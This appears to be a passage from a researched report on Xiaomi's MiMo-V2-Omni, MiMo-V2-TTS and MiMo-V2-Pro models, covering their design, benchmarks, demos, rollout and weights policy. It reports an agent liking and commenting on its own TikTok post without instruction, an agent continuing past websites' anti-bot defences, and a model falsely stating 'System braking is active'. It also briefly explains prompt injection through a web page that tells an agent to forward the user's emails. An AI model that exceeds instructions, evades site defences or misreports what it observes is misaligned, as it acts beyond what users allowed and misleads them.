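The output price fell by 71 per cent from MiMo-V2-Pro to MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but the cost of the output tokens used to run the index fell by only 47 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* page lists 140 million output tokens for the newer model, which would cost about $122, compared with $231 for MiMo-V2-Pro's 77 million. The index had different and harder tests by then, so the newer model does not necessarily use more tokens for the same job.

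## MiMo-V2-Omni and MiMo-V2-TTS

Xiaomi released two other models alongside MiMo-V2-Pro. MiMo-V2-Omni takes in text, images, video and sound, and MiMo-V2-TTS turns text into speech.

### What "omni-modal" means

An omni-modal model accepts text, images, video and audio as input. A text model can handle the same material if other programs first transcribe the speech and caption the pictures.

The difference matters when the words are only part of the message. A customer might leave a shop a voice message saying "Great, another kettle that works perfectly", with a loud rattle in the background. A transcription program passes on only the words, so a text model might record the customer as satisfied. An omni-modal model receives the sound itself, so it might notice the sarcasm and the rattle. With separate tools, though, the shop can replace the transcription program without changing anything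 else, and its staff can read the transcript to find out where a mistake came from.

The term "omni" is less clear about output. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) uses it for systems that accept and produce several kinds of material. MiMo-V2-Omni produces only text, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Omni*. A developer who uses it to build a voice agent has to send that text to a separate speech model, such as MiMo-V2-TTS.

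A model can also accept every kind of input and still combine them poorly. Patel and colleagues wrote 893 questions that combine up to three kinds of material and require the model to answer in the right format. Of the five leading models they tested, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 34.9, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest, at 15.6.

### How MiMo-V2-Omni works

Xiaomi describes a model with separate encoders for images, video and audio, all feeding one shared backbone, which is the main stack of layers. An encoder is a neural network that converts a picture or a sound into lists of numbers, in the same form that a language model uses for its tokens. The attention step can then connect a word in the question to part of a picture or a moment in a recording.

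Xiaomi says it trained the model from the start to learn what is in a scene, what will happen next and what to do about it. Besides reporting a cyclist at the side of the road, a model that has learned to predict might add that the cyclist is about to swerve around a parked van. Xiaomi does not explain what the model had to predict in training, which could have been later video frames, written descriptions of them, or both.

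The model's text output can include tool calls. The model also supports what Xiaomi calls UI grounding, or finding the item on a screen that an instruction refers to. To press an "order" button, for example, the model locates it in a screenshot and gives its position, such as 840 pixels from the left and 1,210 from the top. OpenClaw or another framework then makes the click.

Xiaomi has not disclosed MiMo-V2-Omni's size, and Artificial Analysis lists the model as proprietary. Xiaomi's launch page and release note also omit how much training data it used and how many tokens a picture or a second of video takes up. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5, has 310 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, according to Hugging Face's *MiMo-V2.5*. MiMo-V2-Flash is almost the same size, so MiMo-V2-Omni may have been too, but this is a guess.

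### Healer Alpha, the context window and the price

Healer Alpha's original OpenRouter listing offered the model for free, with a context window of 262,144 tokens and the same logging notice as Hunter Alpha's. OpenRouter now describes it as "an early testing version of MiMo-V2-Omni".

The released model has the same window, which Xiaomi rounds to 256,000 tokens. This is a quarter of MiMo-V2-Pro's. A single answer can be up to 16,384 tokens, or roughly 12,000 words, according to LLM Stats' *Claude Opus 4.6 vs MiMo-V2-Omni* (2026).

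Xiaomi charged $0.40 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens for MiMo-V2-Omni. These were 40 per cent of MiMo-V2-Pro's input price and two-thirds of its output price for shorter prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 12.5 times as much as MiMo-V2-Omni for both input and output.

Developers seem to have used it much less than the flagship, MiMo-V2-Pro. An undated copy of its OpenRouter page shows 578 million prompt tokens in a day, while a similar copy of MiMo-V2-Pro's page shows 244 billion. The copies may come from different periods, but that alone is unlikely to explain a more than 400-fold difference.

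Xiaomi says the model can understand more than ten hours of continuous audio, and demonstrated this with a seven-hour podcast interview with the AI researcher Xie Saining. How much audio fits in the model's context window depends on how many tokens each second takes up. Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio* (2025), a report on an earlier speech model, describes a method that produces 200 sound codes per second and combines them into 6.25 units per second for the language model.

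| Length of audio | Tokens at 6.25 per second | Tokens at 25 per second | Tokens at 200 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 22,500 | 90,000 | 720,000 |
| 7 hours | 157,500 | 630,000 | 5,040,000 |
| 10 hours | 225,000 | 900,000 | 7,200,000 |

At 6.25 tokens per second, ten hours of audio would fit in the context window with some room left, and processing the whole podcast would cost about 6 cents. The window would fill in less than three hours at 25 tokens per second, so MiMo-V2-Omni probably compresses sound about as heavily as the earlier model did, although Xiaomi has not said so.

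The published summary begins "Based on the interview transcript". This may only be loose wording, since Xiaomi says it gave the model the uncut episode in one pass. If the model did receive a transcript, the demonstration tested its handling of long text, not long audio.

### Xiaomi's scores for images, sound and video

All the scores in this table come from Xiaomi, as other publications reported them.

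| Test | What it measures | MiMo-V2-Omni | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU-Pro | Understanding audio | 69.4 | Xiaomi says its overall audio results surpass Gemini 3 Pro's |
| MMMU-Pro | Answering questions about images in many subjects | 76.8 | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.9 |
| FutureOmni | Forecasting events in video | 66.7 | Accounts differ |

The image scores are from The Decoder, and the other two are from van Weelie (2026), *Xiaomi releases MiMo-V2-Pro, MiMo-V2-Omni and MiMo-V2-TTS*. Van Weelie writes that the model beat Gemini 3 Pro on video in Xiaomi's results, while The Decoder writes that it fell short. Xiaomi reported two video tests, so the model may have won one and lost the other. Xiaomi itself claims to beat a named rival on audio and images but makes no such claim for video, which fits The Decoder's account better.

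### Results on agent tests

Xiaomi emphasised two OpenClaw-style benchmarks, PinchBench and ClawEval. MiMo-V2-Omni scored slightly higher than MiMo-V2-Pro on PinchBench but clearly lower on ClawEval. LLM Stats lists those two scores and three more.

| Test | MiMo-V2-Omni | MiMo-V2-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | 81.2 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| ClawEval | 54.8 | 61.5 | 66.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.8 | 78.0 | 80.8 |
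| MM-BrowserComp | 52.0 | | |
| OmniGAIA | 49.8 | | |

The lead on PinchBench is about a twentieth of one task, which is effectively a tie. The gap on ClawEval is seven tasks, if the benchmark had 104 tasks at the time, as Xiaomi's scores suggest. The gap on SWE-bench Verified is 16 problems out of 500. MiMo-V2-Pro was probably the better choice for an agent that works only with text and code.

BestHub's *Xiaomi’s MiMo‑V2‑Omni*, an automatic summary of a Xiaomi post, says the model has the highest average on PinchBench. Xiaomi's chart shows Claude Opus 4.6 three-tenths of a point higher. The summary may be wrong, or MiMo‑V2‑Omni may have led for a while, since the ranking changes as people submit more runs.

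The ClawEval comparison with GPT-5.2 is also uncertain. The Decoder gives GPT-5.2 a score of 59.6 in its discussion of MiMo-V2-Omni, but Xiaomi's figures for the MiMo-V2-Pro launch gave it 50.0. MiMo-V2-Omni's score falls between the two. A different scoring method is unlikely to explain the gap, because Claude Opus 4.6 has 66.3 in both places. Xiaomi may have run GPT-5.2 with two different settings.

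Xiaomi made inconsistent claims about MiMo-V2-Omni's performance. On the launch page, it says the model outperformed Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on several of the main agent measures. In the release note, it describes the model's results on multimodal agent tasks as "on par with Gemini 3 Pro".

The launch page also states that the model "pays no tax" for handling images and sound, meaning that these skills did not weaken its other abilities. Its lower scores than MiMo-V2-Pro on ClawEval and SWE-bench Verified do not disprove this, since Pro is a different and probably larger model. Xiaomi has not published the comparison needed to test the claim, which is between versions of the same model with and without the encoders. For its earlier speech model, Xiaomi reported a small loss in text performance.

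### What outsiders measured

Artificial Analysis gave MiMo-V2-Omni 43.4 on its Intelligence Index, according to a web page that also copies OpenRouter's description of the model. The score is apparently from version 4.0 of the index, because the individual tests listed match that version. MiMo-V2-Pro had 49 and MiMo-V2-Flash had 41, so MiMo-V2-Omni was closer to the older, cheaper model. Its best result was 91.2 per cent on τ²-Bench, the simulated phone support test, and it got only 34.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench Hard.

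These figures are independent of Xiaomi, but the index uses only text, so they do not measure the model's ability to see and hear, its main selling point. The evidence for those abilities comes from Xiaomi's own scores and demonstrations.

On a German version of its page, Artificial Analysis estimates that the model scores 24 on a later, harder index, compared with a median of 12 for similar models. It marks the model as deprecated and recommends a newer release, MiMo-V2-Omni-0327. If 0327 is a date, Xiaomi updated the model nine days after launch.

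### The shopping demonstration

Xiaomi says the agent that bought a phone for a student keen on travel photography finished the whole job without human help. Xiaomi's written account omits many of the results.

| Stage | What the agent did | What Xiaomi's account omits |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Went through more than a dozen posts on Xiaohongshu | Which phone it recommended, and why |
| Comparing prices | Checked several sellers on JD.com | The prices it found |
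| Haggling | Chatted with customer service | Whether it got a discount |
| Ordering | Filled the cart and went through checkout | How long the job took and what it cost in tokens |

The best phone for this student depends on the cameras, the weight and the student's budget, which the instruction did not mention. An agent could complete every step and still buy a phone the student can't afford.

The haggling is the most impressive part, because nobody can script the other side of a conversation. According to the release note, the agent was talking to human customer service staff, but Xiaomi does not say whether they knew they were dealing with a machine. Asking for a lower price is easy, but knowing what another seller charges and when to stop asking is harder. A copy of the chat would have shown whether the agent managed that.

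Many web pages do not use standard buttons and text boxes, so software cannot rely on a page's code to find them. The agent also had to remember what it had read in other browser tabs. Xiaomi says, without explaining how, that the agent recovered when anti-bot systems interrupted it. This is useful to the customer, but it means the agent carried on where a website was trying to keep agents out.

Xiaomi calls the result a "clean test" of the model's own ability because OpenClaw only carried out the model's decisions. That is partly right, but a framework like OpenClaw also affects which instructions the model gets and how it sees each page, which can change the outcome. Running the same job with several models in the same setup would separate the model's ability from the framework's effect.

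In another demonstration, the staff told the agent to make a 15-second video about MiMo-V2-Omni and upload it to TikTok. The agent did so, fixing a problem with a Chinese font along the way. It then liked its own post and left a comment introducing itself, although neither action was in the instruction that Xiaomi quotes. Xiaomi lists this among the achievements. The extra actions did no harm here, but a shopping agent that went beyond its instructions in the same way might add a warranty to the order.

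### The dashcam demonstration

Xiaomi also gave the model a recording of a drive through a coastal town and told it to act as the visual system of a self-driving car and point out risks in real time. The response, which Xiaomi published unedited, lists 19 risks or groups of risks in 6 minutes and 37 seconds of driving.

Some entries describe things that are already visible, such as a silver SUV pulling out from the left at 22 seconds. Others are predictions, such as the one at 5:56 that people could step out from behind the buses parked at a station. A system that only detected pedestrians would report nothing until someone appeared, so this is a fair example of the foresight Xiaomi wanted to show.

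In the entry for 4:13, two pedestrians are crossing ahead and the model writes "System braking is active." This is a serious mistake, because the model had only a recording, which could not show whether any car was braking. It probably wrote what such a system would usually report. In a real car, a false report like this could lead other software or a passenger to assume that the danger was under control.

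The test did not involve real-time driving either, despite the wording of the instruction. Xiaomi writes at the end of the same page that the model currently "processes clips" and names real-time video as a goal. The time beside each warning is therefore its position in the recording, not when the model produced it. If a correct warning arrived three seconds late, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would have gone about 42 metres further.

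Judging the model's list of hazards requires knowing which hazards it missed and which warnings were unnecessary. Unnecessary warnings matter because a model that warned about every parked car would miss very little but be useless to a driver. Xiaomi provides no human expert's list for comparison.

### What a single demonstration can show

If the account is accurate, the demonstration shows that MiMo-V2-Omni can complete a long shopping task on real websites, which many earlier agents could not have done. Outsiders can also check the published response. The braking mistake is visible only because Xiaomi left the text unedited.

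It cannot show how often the model succeeds, because a company can try many times and publish the best result. Xiaomi does not say how many attempts it made. If each attempt has a probability *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
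|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

An agent that fails four times out of five would therefore give the company a good video nine times out of ten. A customer usually wants one phone and makes one attempt, which would succeed only 20 per cent of the time. Thirty attempts with no failures would be much stronger evidence, since an agent that fails one time in ten would complete all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time.

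Xiaomi also chose a task involving its own phones and two websites that its staff presumably know well. An agent that can buy a Xiaomi phone on JD.com may still have trouble changing a flight on an airline's website.

### How MiMo-V2-TTS makes speech

Xiaomi says MiMo-V2-TTS, its text-to-speech model, has its own audio tokenizer, a program that converts sound into codes and back, and uses the "multi-layer codebook" design of its earlier speech model. The *MiMo-Audio* report describes that design in detail, though the numbers for MiMo-V2-TTS may differ from those in the report. Xiaomi has not disclosed the size of MiMo-V2-TTS.

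A digital recording is a series of air pressure measurements, in this case 24,000 per second, which is far too many for a language model to predict one at a time. The tokenizer first reduces each second to 25 frames, each a list of numbers describing 40 milliseconds of sound. It then replaces each list with codes from several codebooks, which are numbered tables of standard sound patterns.

Each codebook after the first corrects the error left by the ones before it. The same method works with a single number, such as 7.38. If the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, the closest entry is 5, which leaves 2.38. The second contains whole numbers from −2 to 2, so it adds 2 and leaves 0.38. The third contains tenths and adds 0.4. The three entries add up to 7.4.

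MiMo-Audio uses eight codebooks for each frame. The first two have 1,024 entries each, and the other six have 128 each. At 25 frames per second, this produces 200 codes, or 1,550 bits, per second, about 1/250 of the bit rate of an uncompressed 16-bit recording. Systems that keep only the content of speech can use fewer codes, but they lose much of what makes a voice recognisable. The extra codes preserve more of the speaker's tone and breathing, as well as background noise.

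Generating 200 codes per second one after another would be slow, so the language model works with groups of four frames. For each group it produces one list of numbers, which a smaller network turns into the 32 codes. Choosing all eight codes for a frame at once would make the sound worse, because each code depends on the errors left by the others, so the smaller network staggers them. In the first step it chooses the first code for frame 1. In the second, it chooses the second code for frame 1 and the first code for frame 2. Continuing this way, it finishes the group in 11 steps instead of 32.

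After pre-training, Xiaomi refined MiMo-V2-TTS with a small set of high-quality examples and then with reinforcement learning. The rewards covered qualities such as natural rhythm, clear words, stable sound and accurate copying of a given voice. These aims can conflict, since sobbing, for example, may make words harder to understand. Xiaomi says it tried to balance stability with expressiveness, but it doesn't explain how it calculated the rewards.

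### How much speech Xiaomi used

Xiaomi gives two figures for the training data. The launch page lists "over 100 million hours" of speech, which is more than 11,000 years, while the release note lists "hundreds of millions of hours".

The *MiMo-Audio* report also contains both expressions. It puts the training set at over 100 million hours, but refers to hundreds of millions of hours when describing how recordings were collected and filtered. The larger figure may refer to the raw recordings and the smaller one to what remained after filtering. MiMo-Audio's second training stage used 2.4 trillion audio tokens at 6.25 per second, or about 107 million hours, which supports the smaller figure for that model.

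Translation is another possible cause. Chinese has a single word for 100 million, and a phrase meaning "upwards of 100 million" can easily become "hundreds of millions" in English. "Over 100 million" is the safer figure for MiMo-V2-TTS because it is true in either case.

### Written instructions, dialects and singing

MiMo-V2-TTS accepts a written description of how the speech should sound, such as "sleepy, just woke up, slightly hoarse", while many text-to-speech systems offer a list of emotions such as "happy" and "sad". A user can combine moods or ask for a change in the middle of a sentence. Xiaomi says "angry but trying to stay calm" produces measurably different speech from either mood alone, but it has not published the measurements.

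The user can also write a cough, a sigh or a laugh into the text. The model generates these sounds as part of the speech, so a speaker can start laughing halfway through a word. An editor who inserts a recorded laugh instead has to match it to the voice and the room.

Without a description, the model bases its delivery on the text. It raises its pitch for a question and stresses words in capitals. Repeated characters affect the rhythm, so a Chinese "no" written five times becomes a rapid refusal. These rules suit dialogue better than some other writing. For example, the model could stress every word of a safety notice printed entirely in capitals, unless the user asks for a calm reading.

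The model speaks Chinese and English, and Xiaomi plans to add other languages. The Chinese varieties Xiaomi lists are Northeastern Mandarin, the Sichuan and Henan dialects, Cantonese and a Taiwanese accent. Cantonese is the most demanding because its tones and much of its everyday vocabulary differ from Mandarin's. The model can also imitate characters, including the Monkey King from *Journey to the West* and Iron Man.

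MiMo-V2-TTS can also sing, using the same model and sound codes as for speech. The codes record pitch and timing, so sung notes need no special format. Xiaomi believes this is the only commercial text-to-speech service that handles both speech and singing in one model, a claim The Decoder repeated without checking. Xiaomi's singing examples contain lyrics but no musical notes, and the company does not explain how a user would choose the tune.

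Xiaomi published recordings of MiMo-V2-TTS at launch but no test scores, so there is no figure to compare with a rival's. A blind listening test would be a simple way to produce a score. The API was free for a limited time at launch, and developers could compare the voices themselves before Xiaomi replaced the model with the MiMo-V2.5-TTS series.

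## Release into products and developer tools

At launch, people could use MiMo-V2-Pro through a paid API, free trials in other companies' tools, and several finished products. Xiaomi did not publish the model's weights (its parameters), so users could not download it and run it on their own computers.

| Kind of access | Who could use it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Paid API | Any developer with an account | From 18 March, with Xiaomi running the model until the end of May |
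| Free trial | Users of partner tools | From the launch until noon on 2 April, Beijing time |
| Products | Users of MiMo Claw, miclaw, Xiaomi's browser and WPS Lingxi | From the launch, with mostly unpublished end dates |
| Open weights | Nobody | Never |

### Two weeks of free access

Xiaomi arranged the free trial with OpenClaw and four coding tools: OpenCode, Kilo Code, Cline and Blackbox. Xiaomi says more than five million developers use OpenCode each month and more than a million use Kilo Code.

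In most of the tools, programmers picked the MiMo entry marked "FREE" from the list of models. OpenClaw users had to get a key from OpenRouter and set the model's name themselves. Programmers who called Xiaomi's API directly had to pay even during the trial.

Kilo, the company behind Kilo Code, offered both MiMo-V2-Pro and MiMo-V2-Omni and ran a contest to build the "worst captcha ever" with them. A captcha is a puzzle a website uses to check that a visitor is human. Blackbox may not have taken part in time, since Xiaomi's instructions, last updated on 28 May, still describe Blackbox's version as in final testing and "coming soon".

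Xiaomi (2026) later extended the trial from one week to two, ending at noon on 2 April. The extension covered the whole partner programme, not only OpenClaw. Xiaomi attributed it to the model's popularity, including first place in OpenRouter's daily and weekly rankings, although free access probably contributed to that popularity.

The extension notice gives 19 March as the global release date, a day later than Xiaomi's release log. A two-week trial ending at noon on 2 April would have started at noon on 19 March, so Xiaomi may have counted it from the day after the announcement.

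Xiaomi's Token Plan subscriptions went on sale the day after the trial ended. Xiaomi's *Feature Updates* (2026) describes four plan sizes, each with a single quota that subscribers could use across MiMo-V2-Pro, MiMo-V2-Omni and MiMo-V2-TTS. Subscribers were still paying for API access, but they bought a monthly allowance instead of paying for each token.

Xiaomi ran a larger giveaway with the next generation of models. From 28 April to 28 May, it offered 100 trillion free tokens to approved applicants and invited more agent frameworks to apply for free access for their users. Xiaomi offered to supply this access itself, and it probably did the same in March, though it has not published the terms of the earlier trial.

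### Switching a tool to a new model

Many tools can switch models easily because AI companies have copied each other's request formats. OpenAI's is the most common. A request in this format contains the model's name and a list of messages, and the answer comes back in a fixed structure. An API is compatible with OpenAI's if it accepts the same requests and returns answers in the same structure.

Suppose that the programmer whose agent is looking for the cause of failing refunds has been using GPT-5.2 and wants to try MiMo-V2-Pro. If the agent uses OpenAI's format, there are three settings to change:

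| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the server | OpenAI's | Xiaomi's, or a reseller's |
| API key, which identifies the account to bill | From OpenAI | From Xiaomi or the reseller |
| Model name | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-V2-Pro |

The code that collects files, runs commands and reads the answers can stay the same. WaveSpeedAI, which resold access to MiMo-V2-Pro, published a working example of about a dozen lines. It uses OpenAI's software library with WaveSpeedAI's address and key and Xiaomi's model name.

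Xiaomi also lists Claude Code as compatible with its subscriptions. Claude Code normally sends requests in Anthropic's format, so Xiaomi presumably accepts that format as well.

A compatible API guarantees only that the two programs can exchange messages. The new model may follow instructions differently, so a prompt refined over months for GPT-5.2 may work less well. The prompt may also lack the opening that Xiaomi strongly recommends, which tells the model that it is MiMo, developed by Xiaomi, and gives today's date.

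The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and programmers often set it to zero to get more consistent answers. Xiaomi warns that when MiMo-V2.5 reasons before answering, it always uses a temperature of 1, whatever value the programmer sets. A tool moved from MiMo-V2-Flash to MiMo-V2.5 would keep running, but its answers could vary more from one run to the next. Programmers can check for this by repeating some old jobs with the new model before relying on it.

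### The products that received the model

A short notice on the Chinese portal Sina, *小米大模型MiMo-V2-Pro发布* (2026), lists MiMo Claw, miclaw, Xiaomi's browser and WPS Lingxi as products that received MiMo-V2-Pro at launch. It does not distinguish tests from general releases.

**MiMo Claw** is a version of OpenClaw that runs on Xiaomi's servers. Users of ordinary OpenClaw have to install it and keep a computer running. MiMo Claw users open an account instead, and the agent can continue a job after they switch off their laptops. As in ordinary OpenClaw, the model plans the work and chooses the tools.

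The March version was apparently a trial. Xiaomi announced its "official release" only in June, and TechNode's *Xiaomi releases MiMo Claw AI agent, raises free access to four hours* (2026) dates it to Tuesday 16 June. By then MiMo Claw ran on MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so MiMo-V2-Pro probably never powered the official version.

Xiaomi raised the daily limit for free users from one hour to four in June, and began selling subscriptions in China starting at 14.9 yuan ($2.20) a month. The official version can create, display and edit Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files with software from the Chinese company Kingsoft. Xiaomi says it can make more than 1,000 consecutive tool calls in one session, though that figure is for the newer model, not MiMo-V2-Pro.

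**WPS Lingxi** is the AI assistant for WPS, Kingsoft's office suite. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, users could ask it questions or assign tasks to an agent called Lingxi Claw. For example, a user might ask what a clause in a contract means, or have the agent create a ten-slide summary of the contract. Kingsoft's software probably handled the document files, because MiMo-V2-Pro could only read and write text, although KOCPC credits the model itself with supporting the four document formats.

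**miclaw** is Xiaomi's agent for its phones. The Sina notice calls it a phone "lobster", a Chinese nickname for agents like OpenClaw. MiMo-V2-Pro presumably turned requests into a series of actions on the phone. The model could not read screenshots, so the phone would have had to describe the screen in text, perhaps with the labels that screen readers use for blind people, or pass the picture to another model.

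The notice does not describe what the model did in **Xiaomi's browser**. Browser assistants commonly summarise pages and answer questions about them, and a model with a large context window would suit long pages.

There is clear evidence of a test phase only for MiMo Claw. Sina and KOCPC report that the model had reached the other products, but not how many users had access, so it is unclear whether every Xiaomi phone or browser had MiMo-V2-Pro in March.

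Agents inside products also bring a security risk, which VentureBeat raised at launch. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a web page might include an instruction to forward the user's latest emails. A chatbot that followed it could only write a bad answer, but an agent with mailbox access could send the emails.

### Why Xiaomi withheld the weights

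In March 2026, Xiaomi offered its new flagship, MiMo-V2-Pro, only as a service, breaking with its earlier practice of open-sourcing its models. When it released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, it wrote, "As usual, we are open-sourcing everything".

VentureBeat reports that Luo Fuli, the head of the MiMo team, said in a post on X that Xiaomi planned to publish a variant of the new release "when the models are stable enough to deserve it". The concern about stability is reasonable because Xiaomi was still changing the model during the Hunter Alpha test. If a published model turned out to be faulty, Xiaomi couldn't recall the copies people had downloaded, though it could quickly replace the model on its own servers.

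Withholding the weights also protected Xiaomi's sales. If Xiaomi had released them under the MIT licence it used for MiMo-V2-Flash, another company could have run MiMo-V2-Pro on its own servers and charged less. Luo did not give this reason, which would have applied regardless of how stable the model was.

VentureBeat objected that companies' security teams could not audit the model properly. A tester using an API can only send prompts and study the answers, while one with the weights can also examine the calculations inside the model or check whether a little extra training removes its safeguards. These methods allow a more thorough search for hidden faults, but do not guarantee finding them.

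Users had other reasons to complain. MiMo-V2-Pro ran only on other companies' servers, so a hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company could not use it, and a laboratory that wanted to repeat an experiment a year later could not count on the same model being available. Both could use MiMo-V2-Flash if they had the hardware.

### What happened to the promise

Xiaomi announced MiMo-V2.5-Pro on 22 April, though it later gave 23 April as the start of the public beta. It published the weights on 28 April, almost six weeks after Luo's promise. The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V2.5 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks* reports that they were released under the MIT licence, the same licence as MiMo-V2-Flash.

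Xiaomi's explanation closely matched Luo's condition. The company wrote that the models had become more capable and more stable during the beta and had "reached the standard for release". It did not define the standard or publish a measure of stability. The beta had lasted only about five days, so most of the improvement over MiMo-V2-Pro must have come before it.

The release included the base version of the model, which suits developers who want to do their own training. Seven chip suppliers, including AMD, Amazon Web Services and Baidu's Kunlun, had the model working on their chips the same day. Xiaomi had probably given them early access, since adapting a trillion-parameter model to a new kind of chip normally takes longer than a day.

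Xiaomi published the weights of MiMo-V2.5, the successor to MiMo-V2-Omni, but The Decoder reports that the new text-to-speech models were available only through the API. Two of the three models launched in March therefore had open-weight successors by the end of April.

MiMo-V2.6 followed in September, again with open weights, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). This time Xiaomi also published much of what an outside team would need to study its reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* lists training environments with automatic checks, the training software, records of training progress, and a nine-billion-parameter model for experiments. Xiaomi spent about $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which few universities could afford to repeat, but the small model makes experiments with the same methods much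 cheaper.

Luo has said that the next generation, MiMo-V3, will have a new architecture. TechNode's *Xiaomi’s MiMo-V3 to adopt new architecture as HySparse2 cuts long-context costs* (2026) reports that its main component, HySparse2, cuts the computation needed to read a million-token prompt to about a fifth, and the KV cache to less than a quarter. The report does not name the model used for comparison. If that model had a design like MiMo-V2.5-Pro's, the cache for a million tokens would shrink from about 54 GB to 12 GB. The report gives no release date for MiMo-V3.

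### The retirement of MiMo-V2-Pro

Xiaomi apparently never released MiMo-V2-Pro's weights. They were not among the weights it published in April or September, and Artificial Analysis still labels the model proprietary on a page that already uses version 5.0 of its index.

Whether Xiaomi kept its promise depends on what Luo meant by "the models". VentureBeat took the plan to be the release of a variant of the March model, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro could reasonably count as one because its parameter counts match. Developers who wanted to run a strong Xiaomi model on their own servers got a better one than they had been promised, but Xiaomi did not release the model behind Hunter Alpha for people who wanted to examine it.

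Xiaomi withdrew the whole V2 family in June. All the dates are in Beijing time.

| Old model | Requests redirected | Name stopped working | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1 June | 30 June | MiMo-V2.5-Pro |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 1 June | 30 June | MiMo-V2.5 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 18 June | 30 June | MiMo-V2.5 |
| MiMo-V2-TTS | 27 June | 30 June | MiMo-V2.5-TTS |

MiMo-V2-Pro was in service under its own name for about eleven weeks. In June, anyone who used "mimo-v2-pro" through Xiaomi's API was testing its successor. Users of MiMo-V2-TTS could hear the change because Xiaomi replaced the default voice.

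Xiaomi has since shut down its API for MiMo-V2.5-Pro too, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can still run that model. Nobody outside Xiaomi can run MiMo-V2-Pro, so outsiders can no longer repeat its March benchmark tests or find out why it scored zero on the million-token graph search.

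## Xiaomi's statements and its share price

Luo Fuli, the head of the MiMo team, called the launch a "quiet ambush" in a post on X on 19 March, Beijing time. The same day Lei Jun, Xiaomi's chief executive, promised at least 60 billion yuan for AI over three years. Xiaomi's shares rose by as much as 5.8 per cent in Hong Kong that Thursday, and on Friday they lost more than they had gained.

### Luo Fuli's post

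Luo wrote that the ambush was not planned, and that she used the term because the move from chatbots to agents had happened so fast that even her team could hardly believe it.

"Not planned" seems an odd description of a week of anonymous testing, because Xiaomi had to arrange the listings with OpenRouter, agree on code names for two models and keep its name out of the chatbot's answers. The reveal also looks deliberately timed, since it came a day before a launch event that Xiaomi must have scheduled in advance.

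Luo was probably referring to the surprise rather than the test. Xiaomi could plan an anonymous listing, but it could not plan for agents to become popular just as its model was ready, or for so many people to mistake the model for DeepSeek V4. Nothing suggests that Xiaomi started the DeepSeek rumour, but the company gained attention from it and did not correct it until the launch.

Luo also commented on why her team moved so quickly, writing that she had seen the same speed while building DeepSeek R1. Her comment was about how a team works, not its technology.

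The best-known part of the post is Luo's order that her staff hold at least 100 conversations with an agent system or quit. The system had impressed her, and she wanted the team to use it. Accounts of the order differ. The technology site CraftRigs (2026) describes a quota of 100 conversations per day, while lzwjava's *AI's Self-Evolution Threatens Work*, a set of AI-generated notes on Luo's views, doesn't specify a time period. *Agent Frameworks Unlock 10x Research Speed*, another summary of her views, refers to 100 "conversation turns" and says she did not enforce the order.

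A hundred separate conversations in a ten-hour day would mean starting a new one every six minutes, whereas a hundred turns might be ten jobs with ten messages each, which is busy but possible.

According to the same summary, the order led to lively group chats about agents among the team's roughly 100 members, and research that had taken 30 to 40 weeks began to take three or four. That tenfold gain is hard to assess without knowing which projects Luo compared. An agent can speed up writing code and running experiments, but the length of a long training run still depends on the chips.

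### Lei Jun's spending figures

Lei said Xiaomi would spend more than 16 billion yuan (about $2.3 billion) on AI research in 2026 and at least 60 billion yuan ($8.7 billion) on AI over three years. He gave these figures on the Chinese social network Weibo and at the launch event on 19 March.

An AI-generated digest on Caixin Global's page gives two conflicting versions of the smaller number. One is that Xiaomi spent more than 16 billion yuan on AI in 2024, and the other is that it had already spent this much in 2026 by 19 March. Xiaomi's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, published the following week, makes both implausible. Xiaomi spent 24.1 billion yuan on research and development (R&D) in 2024, so the first version would mean that AI took two-thirds of it. The second would mean that Xiaomi spent an amount equal to almost half of its 2025 R&D spending in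 11 weeks. CraftRigs reports the 16 billion as a plan for the whole of 2026, which fits the accounts much better.

| Spending | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| All R&D, 2025 | 33.1 billion yuan | 33.1 billion |
| All R&D, planned for 2026 to 2030 | Over 200 billion yuan | Over 40 billion |
| AI, planned for 2026 | Over 16 billion yuan | Over 16 billion |
| AI, planned over three years | At least 60 billion yuan | At least 20 billion |

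Xiaomi's review of the year and its explanation of R&D expenses do not give a separate sum for AI, so they can't confirm Lei's figures, but they do allow a rough check. If R&D spending grew at a steady rate from its 2025 level and totalled exactly 200 billion yuan over the five years, it would grow by about 6.4 per cent a year and come to about 113 billion yuan in 2026 to 2028. Lei's 60 billion would then be more than half of all R&D spending, at a company that also develops phones, cars and its own chips.

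That is a lot, but possible. Xiaomi may spend well over 200 billion, since its R&D spending grew by 38 per cent in 2025. Some of the 60 billion may also be capital spending, such as buying servers, which a company expenses over several years. A server that costs 1 million yuan and lasts five years adds about 200,000 yuan a year to expenses.

The accounts also show little sign of income from AI. Xiaomi reports AI in the same segment as its cars. That segment took in 106.1 billion yuan in 2025, of which 103.3 billion came from cars. Xiaomi attributes the growth in the remainder mainly to after-sales services, accessories and car finance. Its phone agent, miclaw, was still in an invitation-only test in March.

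Xiaomi told investors about the launch in its results announcement, saying that MiMo-V2-Pro ranked first in token usage on OpenRouter from 12 to 23 March. For the first six of those 12 days, the only version on OpenRouter was Hunter Alpha, which was anonymous and free. An investor who read only this passage could easily have thought that all of the usage came from the finished model under Xiaomi's name.

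### What the shares did

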